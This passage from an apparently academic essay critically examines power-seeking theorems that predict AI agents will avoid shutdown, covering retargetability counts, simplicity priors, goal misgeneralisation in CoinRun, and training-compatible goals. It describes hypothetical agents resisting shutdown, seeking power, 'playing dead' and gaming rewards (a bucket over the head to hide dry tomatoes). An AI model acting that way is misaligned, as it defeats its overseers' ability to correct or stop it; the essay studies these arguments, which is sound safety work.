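Thorstad's Dreamland, the closed network of harmless states that replaces shutdown, creates an uneven split like that of the robot's arm positions, but on a much larger scale. Suppose there are 900 states in Dreamland and 100 outside, all with different rewards. If a patient agent can stay in any state, its favourite is in Dreamland in 90% of the arrangements of these rewards. Turner and Tadepalli's results extend this to satisficers, minimisers and the other procedures that choose by expected utility.

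If defenders of the theorem accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, they have to answer Thorstad's point that this gives designers an easy fix. One reply is that the fix works only on agents nobody wants. An agent that prefers Dreamland to its job is useless, so its developers would keep training it until it cared about the outside world. This is convincing, but it assumes that training can select a minority of the orbit. If training can produce agents that reject Dreamland, then counting how many agents resist shutdown gives us no reason, by itself, to think training can't produce agents that accept it.

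They could also reply that a real Dreamland would have to run on a computer, and that an agent that controlled the outside world could build a larger computer with more states, so it would have more options outside after all. That may be true, but most of the extra options would be different ways of counting sheep. It would be strange if our estimate of how dangerous an agent is depended on how many such states a computer can hold.

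Alternatively, one could say that agents would value Dreamland's similar states alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but argues that accepting it means giving up the counting that supports the conclusion about shutdown.

That is slightly too strong, because outcomes can also be counted by their features, as in Turner's results. If an agent's reward depends on what it builds or collects, all the states in Dreamland count as one outcome because they have the same features. There can then be a majority for staying outside again, provided that the agent can bring about enough different combinations of features there. But the defender has to say which features real agents care about. If the only relevant feature is whether people come to harm, Dreamland is as good as any harmless state outside, and there is no majority for staying out of it.

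### What a reward signal can distinguish

The best reply to all these examples is to count only the outcomes that a real objective or training signal can distinguish. This rules out the googolplex of ghost states. It also rules out the robot's arm positions, the unread blog and most of Dreamland, unless somebody builds a reward that depends on them. In many cases, we can check whether a reward does by reading the code that calculates it.

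"Can distinguish" has two meanings, though. A reward function that takes game screens as input could give every screen a different number. On this reading, the outcomes in *Montezuma's Revenge* are screens, and the majority for leaving the first room is very large. But almost all the functions in a typical orbit assign numbers to screens with no pattern that a designer would recognise, so the random-goals objection applies fully to them.

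The other reading counts only the distinctions that a particular reward function makes. The game's standard reward gives points for collecting items, opening doors and completing the level. This reading gives a more realistic list of features, but the list depends on the goal the designers chose. Obeying a shutdown request is a feature if they reward a robot for it, but if they reward only clean rooms, shutdown matters only because the robot can't clean while it is off.

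Permutations add very little to the cleaning robot example. Suppose there are three dirty rooms, each with a positive weight. The robot can clean any of them if it stays on and none if it shuts down, so it stays on however the weights are arranged, and we can see this without counting arrangements. The argument is the ordinary instrumental one, that the robot needs to be on to get what its designers rewarded.

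The reply therefore answers the objection that outcomes can be described arbitrarily, but the count still depends on how people choose goals. The reply also assumes that the trained agent makes the same distinctions as its training signal. A robot rewarded for clean rooms might learn to care about how the rooms look to its camera, and the outcomes that matter to it would then differ from those in the reward code.

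## What if designers and training favour some parameter settings over others?

The theorem's count gives a probability if every member of an orbit has equal weight, but there is no reason to expect designers or training processes to weight the members equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They compare the count to a vote in which each permuted version has one ballot, then point out that people may be more likely to specify some versions than others. They also warn that even designers trying to specify a good reward function may find it hard to avoid one that encourages harmful power-seeking. If the weights are unequal, a small minority of an orbit can together be more probable than all the rest, and the random-goals objection applies again.

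### One agent or many?

In a forum discussion of an introductory article about the theorems, a critic argued that the theorems describe an ensemble of agents trained under different settings, so we can learn little from them about a particular agent trained for a purpose.

The critic's example is a game that lasts up to a million steps. At each step the agent either quits or continues, and it gets a reward only if it quits at one particular step. There are a million such reward functions, one for each step, and all but one favour continuing at the start. But a designer who wants the agent to quit at step 436 can choose the reward function for that step. The critic added that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model, exists to concentrate probability on the settings people like.

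The article's author replied that the setting belongs to the training procedure, not to the agent, and that the theorems average over reward functions. The author and the critic were partly talking about different things, because the definition of power averages over reward functions, while the orbit count compares settings that would produce different agents. The author accepted the critic's description of the orbit count, at least for Turner's own work.

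Turner and Tadepalli predict that advanced reinforcement learning will train agents that tend to seek power "for most settings of the reward function", but in their conclusion they omit this phrase and write that the trained agents "will tend to seek power over the world". If "tend" has its technical meaning, the two statements agree. If it has its everyday meaning, the conclusion is a forecast, and the theorem doesn't support it without an assumption about the weights.

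### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad argues that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about its behaviour from what it would do if we rearranged them.

The count might still matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values, and Thorstad considers this the most natural way to understand the worry. Suppose an agent values being switched off at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of these values would make it avoid shutdown. Its designers seem to have been lucky, since a slightly different design or training environment might have produced an agent that resists shutdown.

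To show what is wrong with this, Thorstad describes meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. Thorstad values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a person who thinks robbing her is mildly good and helping her is terrible. A few people may have had such values, but it isn't plausible that Thorstad could easily have been one of them, even with different parents, genes and upbringing.

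Adding more bad options hardly changes this. Suppose Thorstad could also blackmail the old lady, which he values at −150, or murder her, which he values at −500. With two options, the arrangements split evenly between helping and harming. With four, 18 of the 24 arrangements favour a crime, but the old lady is in no more danger than before.

Listing more options creates more arrangements, but the probability of each arrangement depends on how people come to have their values. As the list of crimes grows, the arrangement that favours helping keeps nearly all of its probability, and the others share the small remainder.

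This is convincing about people, but whether it carries over to AI depends on how AI systems get their values, which the theorems don't model. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, had already objected that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. If so, they show at most that designers should use some judgment, and anyone who thinks good judgment will be hard to exercise has to argue for that.

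But Thorstad also has to defend a claim about training. The reply about the old lady applies to agents that are reasonably good at learning values and whose designers have chosen their training environments reasonably well. An example about a person with an ordinary upbringing doesn't establish that future AI systems will fit this description.

### How much bias can a majority absorb?

We can calculate how unequal the weights must be before a majority stops being informative. Suppose a procedure is n-retargetable from A to B, and each setting that favours A is at most r times as probable as each of its n permuted versions. Equal weights correspond to r = 1. Then, within any orbit,

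P(setting favours B) ≥ sum over θ in O_A of [P(φ₁·θ) + … + P(φₙ·θ)]

≥ sum over θ in O_A of n × P(θ) / r

= (n / r) × P(setting favours A)

The first line holds because the permuted versions all favour B and are all different, as in the proof of the theorem. The second line uses the assumption about r. Summing over the orbits gives the same inequality for the whole distribution, so a setting that favours B is at least n/r times as likely as one that favours A.

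For the household robot, n is 2. If its designers are three times as likely to give the highest reward to the off state as to each of the two rooms, the bound guarantees only that staying on is at least two thirds as likely as shutting down. The bound is exact here, and this fairly modest bias is enough to reverse the majority, since the robot shuts down with probability 3/5 and stays on with probability 2/5.

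A larger majority can absorb more bias. The table shows what the bound guarantees when n = 1,000, assuming that there are no ties.

| r | n/r | Highest possible chance that the setting favours A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.00095 | 99.9% |

With r = 10, settings that favour B are still at least 100 times as likely as those that favour A. This conclusion holds even if an orbit's members are not equally likely, as long as their likelihoods don't differ too much.

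The last row represents a preference for simple goals. A simplicity prior is a probability distribution that halves a goal's probability for every extra bit in its shortest description. If a setting that favours A has a description 20 bits shorter than those of its permuted versions, it is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as probable as each of them. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary computer text. The bound then guarantees only that B is at least about a thousandth as likely as A.

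This doesn't show that A is likely. The bound uses the largest ratio between a setting and any of its permuted versions, and the other ratios may be much smaller. Suppose one setting favours A and has 1,000 permuted versions that favour B. One of these is a million times less probable than the original, but the other 999 are as probable as the original. Then r is a million and the bound is uninformative, yet B is 999 times as likely as A. There may also be settings that favour B without being permuted versions of anything that favours A, and the bound doesn't count them. When the bound is uninformative, we have to find out the actual weights.

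### Why a simplicity prior can cancel the count

In a 2021 post, Turner tried to show that a simplicity prior can't rule out power-seeking. Suppose a short program calculates a reward function that doesn't favour keeping options open. A slightly longer program can run the original and swap the states, which gives a permuted reward function that does favour keeping options open. If the extra instructions take C bits, power-seeking reward functions together have at least 2^−C times the probability of the others.

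C depends on the environment, because the longer program needs a description of the environment to find a suitable swap. Turner originally thought it didn't. A critic on the forum estimated that even a very simple environment would need far more than 100 bits. At 100 bits, the guaranteed factor is about 10^−30. Turner corrected the post but still thought the true factor was much larger, because many permutations would work and there are other ways to write a power-seeking reward function.

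A defender of the theorems suggested that a large number of permutations would make up for the extra length of each description. The critic replied that a program also has to specify which permutation it uses, and the defender withdrew the claim. Specifying one of 1,000 permutations takes about 10 bits, which makes each permuted version about 1,024 times less probable than the original. The bound is then 1,000/1,024, or about 0.98. With a million permutations, specifying one takes about 20 bits, and the bound is again close to one.

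By this argument, a larger majority does not strengthen the case for B under a simplicity prior, because each alternative takes a longer description to specify when there are more of them. The argument gives only a lower bound, and some permutations have much shorter descriptions than others. But it does show that B can fail to be more likely than A even when n is very large.

### Which way do the biases lean?

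The ratio r combines everything that makes some settings likelier than others. Some of these influences favour A and some favour B.

Designers' choice of objective is rarely neutral, but whether it favours survival or shutdown depends on what they reward. Designers who write acceptance of shutdown into a robot's reward function favour the off state, while those who reward only clean rooms favour staying on, probably without having thought about shutdown at all. Pac-Man's designers award points for eating things, so they favour survival. Designers' intentions are enough to break the symmetry between an orbit's members, but we can't tell which members benefit just from knowing that designers have intentions.

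The restriction to useful tasks usually favours B if B means staying on, since few people would buy a household robot whose main goal is to be switched off. However, a bias towards staying on doesn't have to be a bias towards harming people. Thorstad points out that an agent has power in the theorems' sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. If A means leaving people in charge and B means taking control from them, developers have a commercial reason to prefer A. Turner suspects that the two meanings of B are hard to separate, because most outcomes that require power would require the agent to gain power over people first.

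The learning process is the hardest to judge. It may favour goals that are simple or already found in its training data. "Be off" and "make as many paperclips as possible" are both simple goals, so it is unclear whether a bias towards simplicity makes power-seeking more or less likely until we know how a system represents its goals. One forum critic suggested that neural networks may be good at learning to follow rules and bad at learning to plan for outcomes, in which case they could do well on almost any reward function without seeking power. Turner agreed that such biases were important.

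Familiarity may favour A in systems that learn from human writing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours to test cancer treatments as quickly as possible. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older language model from OpenAI, whether it would do this if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. It refused and said that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is some evidence that a model can fill in what a badly worded goal leaves out. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do if it could act on the goal, since a system may understand why something is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Thorstad also makes this distinction, and asks those who expect a superintelligent agent to lack the motivation to explain why.

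These influences can partly offset each other. Suppose the designers make a setting that favours A 50 times as probable as each of its permuted versions, while the demand for useful systems makes it 10 times less probable. If the effects multiply, r is 5. With n = 1,000, B is then at least 200 times as likely as A. If the learning process also favours A by 20 bits, a factor of about a million, r rises to about five million and the bound is uninformative again. Nobody has measured these numbers for a real system.

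### Turner's ways out

Turner's November 2021 post on satisficers already listed ways to escape its conclusions, including knowing a lot about the objective in advance. In Turner's example, an agent sees a green pixel if and only if it has sought power, and we know that its utility function assigns zero whenever a green pixel appears. That knowledge would be enough reason to stop expecting the agent to seek power, however many permuted versions of the function favour doing so.

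Turner called the example contrived and the approach risky, because much of the difficulty of alignment comes from not knowing what will happen when we specify an objective. A designer may know every line of a reward function and still fail to foresee which behaviour will score highest.

Besides imitation learning and other procedures with a built-in bias towards A, the list included the possibility that the symmetries between options don't hold. Turner thought exact symmetries would often fail but expected the power-seeking tendency to persist, since a slightly irregular environment wouldn't stop agents from trying to stay alive. Turner also didn't expect much help from switching to a formal model where the theorems don't apply. The remaining suggestion was to avoid building agents, for instance by studying what a trained model has learned instead of letting it act.

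So Turner accepted the main point of the random-goals objection years before Thorstad argued for it. They disagree about how much designers can know in advance.

### Does the count measure possible mistakes?

In the post, Turner also interpreted the count of permuted settings as a count of possible mistakes, arguing that the more ways there are to get an objective wrong, the more likely it is, before we know anything else, that designers have got it wrong. On this interpretation, the count matters even if designers don't choose goals at random.

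Turner had earlier compared specifying a reward function to the first click in Minesweeper, a computer game in which the player has to avoid hidden mines. The theorem is like learning that for every tile, either that tile or its reflection across the board's diagonal hides a mine. The mines then can't all be in the right half of the board, because some tiles in the left half have reflections that are also in the left half. But a player who knows that a particular tile is safe can still click on it.

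Whether the number of possible mistakes matters depends on how mistakes happen. Someone dialling a ten-digit phone number could dial any of almost ten billion wrong numbers, but most people get it right. When they don't, they are usually off by a digit or two. Adding an eleventh digit would multiply the possible wrong numbers by ten without making people misdial ten times as often.

Suppose designers make a mistake 1% of the time. If every possible mistake leads to B, then B has a probability of 1%, whether there are ten possible mistakes or ten million. Suppose instead that each possible mistake has its own 0.1% chance, independently of the others. With 1,000 possible mistakes, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The number of possible mistakes matters here because each new one adds to the risk, whereas in the first case it only divides up a fixed risk.

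The mistakes reading therefore needs its own probability distribution over errors, which replaces an assumption about how designers choose goals with one about how they fail. This is an improvement, because it is more reasonable to claim ignorance of people's mistakes than of their intentions. But permuted settings are a poor model of separate risks, because a designer writes one reward function and doesn't run a separate risk of mistakenly swapping the value of shutdown with that of each other outcome.

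Real specification errors often don't look like permutations. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for having as few visibly dry tomatoes as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head. Suppose the designers wanted to give watered tomatoes a value of 1 and dry tomatoes a value of 0, whether or not the agent could see them. Their reward function in effect gave 1 to watered tomatoes, 0 to dry tomatoes in view and 1 to dry tomatoes out of view. No rearrangement of 1, 0, 0 produces 1, 0, 1, so the mistake led to a different orbit. The theorem compares settings within an orbit, so it can't be used to estimate how likely such a mistake is.

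Errors like this one may still support Turner's worry, because the designers left something out and omissions can favour B, as they do for the robot rewarded only for clean rooms. A distribution based on the mistakes people actually make might favour B more strongly than the count does, though the evidence for this would come from the mistakes, not from the theorem. Thorstad accepts that such errors could be dramatic if people had to give agents their goals as simple formal instructions, but argues that we can't assume superintelligent agents would need to receive goals this way.

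The count does measure how precise designers have to be, without assuming how likely each setting is. If one setting in 1,001 favours A, singling it out takes about ten bits, or the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. In Turner's example of the two-by-two-pixel image, where utility can depend on every image the agent sees, it takes about 98 bits. Neither amount is large compared with the information developers put into training a model. But the answers have to be right, and the agent has to learn them from a limited set of training situations.

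## Does considering only goals that fit the training data remove the assumption?

Many goals can fit everything an agent did in training and still lead to different actions elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, use this to apply the retargetability theorem to trained agents. They accept that an agent's goal isn't a random pick from all possible goals, because training shapes it to reflect what people want. They therefore consider only the goals that training leaves open, and prove that most of these favour avoiding shutdown in a certain kind of new situation. But to predict what a trained agent will do, they still assume that its goal is picked uniformly at random, now from this smaller set.

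### Goals that fit the same levels

The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent takes the action with the highest expected reward in every state it visited during training.

Krakovna and Kramar's example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. On those levels, the same moves reach both the coin and the end of the level, so both goals fit the training data. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

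The set also contains much stranger goals, such as reaching the coin on every training level and standing in the bottom left corner on all other levels. The proof depends on including goals like this.

### Swapping the reward for shutdown

Suppose a robot trained in one house starts work in a warehouse it has never seen. It can either shut down or go to one of nine rooms and stay there. Krakovna and Kramar's proof has three steps in this case.

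1. Training says nothing about the new rewards. The robot never visited the warehouse or the off state in training, so permuting their rewards gives another training-compatible goal.
2. A room can pay more than once. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the off state pays its reward only once, while the robot can collect a room's reward again and again. Let V be the expected number of visits to a room, with later visits discounted. If the robot enters the room on its first step and stays, V = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1.
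3. Swapping the two rewards reverses the choice. Let x be the reward for shutdown and y the reward for a room. If shutdown is strictly best, then x > yV, and if V is above 1, x is also greater than y. After the swap, staying in the room is worth xV and shutting down is worth only y, so the robot stays on.

The nine swaps produce nine different goals, because each gives the large reward x to a different room. The robot is therefore 9-retargetable away from shutdown, and at least 9/10 of the goals in each orbit avoid it, ignoring ties. In general, the share is at least n/(n + 1), where n is the number of states with V above 1 that the robot can revisit. A higher γ can increase n by raising V above 1 for more distant rooms. For a room that takes five steps to reach, V is 0.80 at γ = 0.7 and 6.56 at γ = 0.9.

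The table shows what happens in three orbits at γ = 0.9, if every room is one step away (so V = 10).

| Rewards of the off state and nine rooms, in any order | Arrangements that favour shutdown | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 9, 8, …, 1 | One in ten | Shutdown wins only when it has the 100, because the best room is then worth 9 × 10 = 90 |
| 10, 9, 8, …, 1 | None | Even if shutdown has the 10, the best room is worth 90 |
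| −2, −3, −4, …, −11 | All | Staying on costs at least 20 in total, and shutting down costs at most 11 |

The guaranteed nine in ten is the exact share in the first row and an underestimate in the second. At γ = 0.99, V is 100, and no arrangement in the first row favours shutdown either. For a patient agent, then, the conclusion depends less on the counting than on the assumption that shutdown gives reward once while a room can give it forever. If the off state gave reward at every step, as it did for the household robot, one arrangement in ten would favour shutdown in all three rows.

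### What the proof assumes

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions, and hope that others will relax them and investigate how likely they are to hold:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random choice from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount rate γ is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

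The third row of the table shows how much depends on the ban on negative rewards. The robot's training doesn't rule out negative rewards for the warehouse and the off state, so the assumption has to exclude them.

The first assumption is also substantial. Krakovna and Kramar think of a goal as a set of internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes, and for simplicity treat it as a reward function. The CoinRun agents show why this may be too simple. They had one component that chose moves and a critic that estimated how good each state was. The critic gave the highest value to states next to the end wall, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The agent's moves fit the goal "move right" and the critic's estimates fit "reach the wall", so it isn't obvious which reward function the agent learned.

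The last assumption ensures that the rewards of all the states the agent can reach are free to vary. The proof also needs a condition that Krakovna and Kramar don't list, which is that the agent couldn't have reached the new states during training. Suppose the robot could have walked from the house into the warehouse on any day of its training, but never did. A goal that gives one of the warehouse's rooms an enormous reward would have made walking there the best action, so it is not training-compatible, and step 1 fails. CoinRun avoids this problem because an agent can't move from one level to another. But if an agent passed up many chances during training to disable its off switch, we already know something about how it values the result.

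### Can a weaker assumption replace the uniform draw?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls the random choice "Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward" and notes that it must be stated more precisely when there are infinitely many reward functions. Doubling every reward in a compatible goal gives another compatible goal, so rewards can grow without limit, and no probability distribution can be uniform over all compatible goals. One solution Thorstad suggests is to allow only a finite range of reward values, such as whole numbers from 0 to 100.

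As with the earlier counts, though, it is enough that swapping the rewards of two unvisited states never changes a goal's probability. Avoiding shutdown is then at least n times as likely as choosing it, whatever values the agent assigns to familiar states. The n/r bound also covers distributions that are not fully symmetric. If each goal that favours shutdown is at most three times as probable as each of its nine permuted versions, avoiding shutdown is still at least three times as likely as choosing it.

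Considering only goals that fit the training data improves on counting all possible goals, because the designers' intentions now affect which goals are counted, through the training data. But the symmetry still holds only if the agent has learned nothing from training about which unvisited states are better than others.

### New states resemble old ones

The CoinRun results are strong evidence against this symmetry. Suppose each new level has 100 places the agent could head for. Under the symmetry, each place is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, independently of the other levels. The agent would then have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of favouring the right-hand end on ten new levels in a row. But the agents generally ran to the right-hand end, and Langosco and colleagues got consistent behaviour when they repeated the training with different random seeds.

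In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Pursuing yellow objects and pursuing lines fit the training equally well, but the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. They conclude that goal misgeneralisation depends mostly on inductive biases, a learner's built-in preferences for some patterns over others.

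These biases can also favour the intended goal. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it on new levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins in the rightmost fifth of the level also went for coins everywhere else. A goal that ignores coins in the other four fifths would have fitted the training just as well.

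Thorstad also gives the example of an unattended albino snake. As with the old lady, listing more bad options hardly changes what a decent person will do. Someone who has never seen an albino snake still knows not to steal it, because they can draw on experience with other animals and other people's property. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent might learn from familiar cases that it should honour shutdown requests, especially urgent ones made for good reasons.

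Resemblance among the rooms also undermines the factor n. If the warehouse's nine rooms look alike, the robot will probably value them alike. Suppose it values shutdown at 20 and every room at 1, so that it shuts down at γ = 0.9. Swapping shutdown's reward with one room's gives that room 20 and leaves the other eight at 1, even though all nine look identical. The robot would hardly ever learn such a goal. A more realistic alternative gives all nine rooms 20 and shutdown 1. But that goal has nine 20s instead of one, so it belongs to a different orbit, and the theorem doesn't compare one orbit with another.

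Thorstad's argument defeats the assumption that goals are drawn uniformly, but it doesn't show that the robot will accept shutdown. If its designers only ever rewarded it for working in rooms, a new room resembles something it was rewarded for, while the off state resembles nothing it knows. It might then be even more likely to stay on than the count suggests. If they often rewarded it for obeying shutdown requests, a new request resembles those, so it might comply. Thorstad agrees that including more such requests in training might improve safety, but points out that the theorem isn't an argument for doing so. A learner can also pick up the wrong resemblance, as the CoinRun agents did.

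### The same rewards with different training methods

The probability of each compatible goal also depends on the training method. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent reached the coin on 59% of levels where the coin was placed at random, compared with 56% for a baseline agent. The standard agent ran straight past coins. An agent with a different learning algorithm learned to pursue the coin. It kept learning on the new levels but received no information about rewards there.

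Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so an agent that runs to the end loses little if levels that separate the coin from the end are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests an alternative that minimises the agent's largest shortfall on any level, so rare levels matter as much as common ones. In theory, an ideal version of this method is guaranteed to be robust to goal misgeneralisation, while an ideal version of ordinary training isn't. In experiments, current versions sometimes misgeneralised, but less than ordinary training did. These results show that Krakovna and Kramar's set may be too narrow, since ordinary training can produce an agent whose goal is only approximately optimal on the training levels.

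### Is the result still informative?

Turner raised a similar objection in an online discussion of Krakovna and Kramar's result. Researchers had trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right part of a maze. Before seeing how the agent behaved in new mazes, Turner predicted that it would tend to go to the top right and look for cheese there. The agent did roughly that, which would have been very unlikely if its goal had been chosen at random from the compatible set.

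Krakovna agreed that the set doesn't predict how an agent will generalise, but argued that it can still predict power-seeking. Even if we don't know which goal an agent has learned, we can expect it to avoid shutdown if most of the candidate goals favour doing so. Krakovna also expected agents with the kind of motivations Turner described to seek power to some extent. That is plausible, but as with the cleaning robot, it follows from the ordinary instrumental argument, which doesn't require permutations or a random draw.

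The proof shows, without any assumption about probability, that perfect behaviour in training can't guarantee that an agent will shut down in a new situation, because for every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least n others don't. This is useful to anyone who relies on tests, but it gives no estimate of how likely failure is. Clark similarly concludes that the result moves the idealisation from optimality to training-compatibility "rather than discharging it".

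### Small changes instead of large ones

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, dropped the random draw of goals and asked whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will also do so in a slightly different one. They proved a guarantee for nearly optimal agents with a known reward function. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal is expected to shut down in fewer than N steps. Then, in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal is expected to shut down in fewer than N + 1 steps, as long as it doesn't "play dead".

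An agent plays dead if it moves to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change to the environment, yet the agent may then never shut down.

Their other guarantee, for systems such as language models, doesn't require a reward function. It limits how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall as the model's inputs move away from those in testing. Both guarantees rely on the similarity between old and new situations, which the uniform draw doesn't take into account. But neither covers a change as large as the robot's move to the warehouse. The first also requires knowing which reward function the agent optimises, so it doesn't solve goal misgeneralisation, as Gunter and colleagues acknowledge.

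## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning meet the conditions?

Most of the procedures discussed so far choose directly among outcomes, but AI agents usually come from a training process. Turner and Tadepalli treat training as a decision procedure that takes a reward function θ and produces an agent. Training involves chance, so the same reward function can produce different agents. p(A | θ) is therefore the probability that training on θ produces an agent that ends up in A.

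The arguments that such processes are retargetable date from 2021 and 2022. They consist of calculations for very small problems and reasoning about published algorithms. Experiments came later and mostly test other claims.

### Turner's training criterion

Turner's November 2021 post on satisficers gives a condition for training processes. Suppose B contains n copies of A, called B₁, …, Bₙ, and the permutations φ₁, …, φₙ turn A into these copies. The criterion is that for every reward function θ under consideration and every i,

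p(Bᵢ | φᵢ·θ) ≥ p(A | θ)

If training on some reward function leads to A 90% of the time, then training on the permuted reward function must lead to the matching part of B at least 90% of the time. When this holds, at least n times as many reward functions favour B as favour A.

The proof is short if every trained agent ends up in either A or B. If θ favours A, then p(A | θ) is above ½. By the criterion, p(Bᵢ | φᵢ·θ) is also above ½, so the permuted reward function favours B. Two separate copies can't both have a probability above ½ under the same reward function, so different permutations never lead to the same function. If agents can also end up outside both sets, the criterion still guarantees a one-to-one majority, but the factor n also requires the condition on other copies in Turner and Tadepalli's lemma.

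Turner's example is a simulated robot rewarded for moving along one axis. If we reward movement along the other axis instead, training should produce robots that move along that axis at least as reliably.

To check the criterion, we would train many agents on each of several reward functions in an orbit, starting from different random weights, and record where they end up. Turner considers this feasible in simulations, though only for a sample of reward functions. If ten outcomes have ten different rewards, the orbit contains 3,628,800 reward functions. If only one outcome has a reward, the orbit contains ten, and training 50 agents on each would take 500 runs. That is practical for a small game, but not for a leading language model. Turner adds that if training can't easily redirect agents between reasonable objectives, any power-seeking we see must have another cause.

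### Three actions, then a trillion

Turner calculates a small example. An agent can go up to candy, right to chocolate, or down to a hug. It learns by tabular Q-learning, keeping a table of the estimated value of each action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it explores by trying one of the others. All estimates start at −100, and trying an action once replaces its estimate with the true reward. One outcome has a reward of 1, the other two have 0, and training lasts 100 steps.

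The agent can fail to learn the best action only if it never tries it. It misses that action on the first step with probability 2/3, and on each later step with probability 1 − ε/2. Therefore

P(never tries the best action) = (2/3) × (1 − ε/2)⁹⁹

At ε = 0.1, the trained agent chooses the rewarded outcome about 99.6% of the time, whichever outcome that is. Let A be the hug and B the two sweets. When the hug is the rewarded outcome, swapping its reward with that of either sweet makes the agent choose that sweet equally often. The criterion therefore holds, and twice as many of these reward functions lead the agent to favour a sweet as lead it to favour the hug.

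Stopping training early keeps the symmetry but enlarges the majority, because the reward has less influence on the agent. If training ends after six steps or fewer, the agent is more likely to choose a sweet than the hug even when only the hug has a reward, because two of the three actions lead to sweets. The agent therefore favours B under all three reward functions.

Turner then changes the example so that there are a trillion actions. Two lead to the chocolate, and the rest are split evenly between the candy and the hug. In 100 steps, the agent has at most about a 1 in 5 billion chance of finding the chocolate. If the hug has the reward, training still produces an agent that chooses it more than 99% of the time. If we swap the hug's reward with the chocolate's, training almost never produces an agent that chooses the chocolate, so the criterion fails.

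Strictly speaking, the two-to-one count still holds. When only the chocolate has a reward, the candy and the hug are equally likely, and the tiny chance of chocolate makes B slightly more likely overall. But if we picked the rewarded outcome at random, half of the trained agents would choose the hug, up from a third in the version with three actions. If the candy were as hard to find as the chocolate, nearly all of them would choose the hug, whatever we rewarded.

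With unlimited training, Q-learning finds the best policy, so the theorems about optimal agents apply. But at ε = 0.1, this agent would need about five trillion steps on average to find the chocolate once.

### How the starting point can decide the result

Turner and Tadepalli prove a similar result for the first move in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They treat it as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. A is climbing down the ladder, and B contains the other four moves. The agent learns in the same way as before, for T trials. If one move has the highest reward, the trained agent chooses it with a probability of at least

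1 − (1 − ε/4)^T

because, at worst, the agent tries that move only when it explores, and then only one time in four. They conclude that this training process is 4-retargetable from A to B when T is 100.

Their proof treats the probability as close to 1, but they don't specify ε. The guaranteed minimum is 92% at ε = 0.1 but only 22% at ε = 0.01, where the initial estimates can determine the result. Suppose the table starts with an estimate of 100 for climbing down and −100 for every other move, and the true rewards all lie in between. The agent then keeps climbing down until it happens to try a better move.

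| Moves better than climbing down | Chance of still climbing down after 100 trials, ε = 0.1 | Same chance, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 8% | 78% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 47% |
| 4 | Below 0.01% | 37% |

Each row covers one fifth of the possible arrangements of five different rewards. With more exploration, four fifths of the arrangements favour the other moves, as Turner and Tadepalli say. With less exploration, the majority reverses, and three fifths favour climbing down.

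They expect such effects to disappear with enough training. They conjecture that, under mild conditions, a learning process that converges to a procedure with an orbit-level tendency will have that tendency after some finite time. The conjecture doesn't specify how long this takes, and developers stop training when an agent is good enough for its purpose.

### Agents that never leave the first room

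Turner and Tadepalli also discuss two algorithms that researchers had tried on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Here θ is a list of four rewards, one each for finishing with a key, a sword, a torch or an amulet.

DQN, published in 2015, is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. It scored zero on this game in earlier published results. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key, which the player needs to leave the room. An agent that never gets an item never receives a reward for one, so changing the four numbers can't affect its training. DQN therefore stays in the first room under every θ, like the procedure that always picks the ghost. Turner and Tadepalli based this conclusion on the published score and didn't retrain DQN with permuted rewards.

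They then imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find a sword. They argue that it will stay in the first room only if the key is worth more than the sword, so swapping the two rewards makes it leave. But they also say that an agent that leaves can finish with both a sword and a key. If all items have positive rewards, having both is always better than having just the key, so a competent agent would leave without any swap. This is the same ordinary instrumental argument as in the example of the robot that cleans rooms.

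Go-Explore, published in 2021, remembers how to return to places it has reached and explores from there. Turner and Tadepalli think it is probably good at exploring with these rewards, and therefore more retargetable than DQN. They don't test this either.

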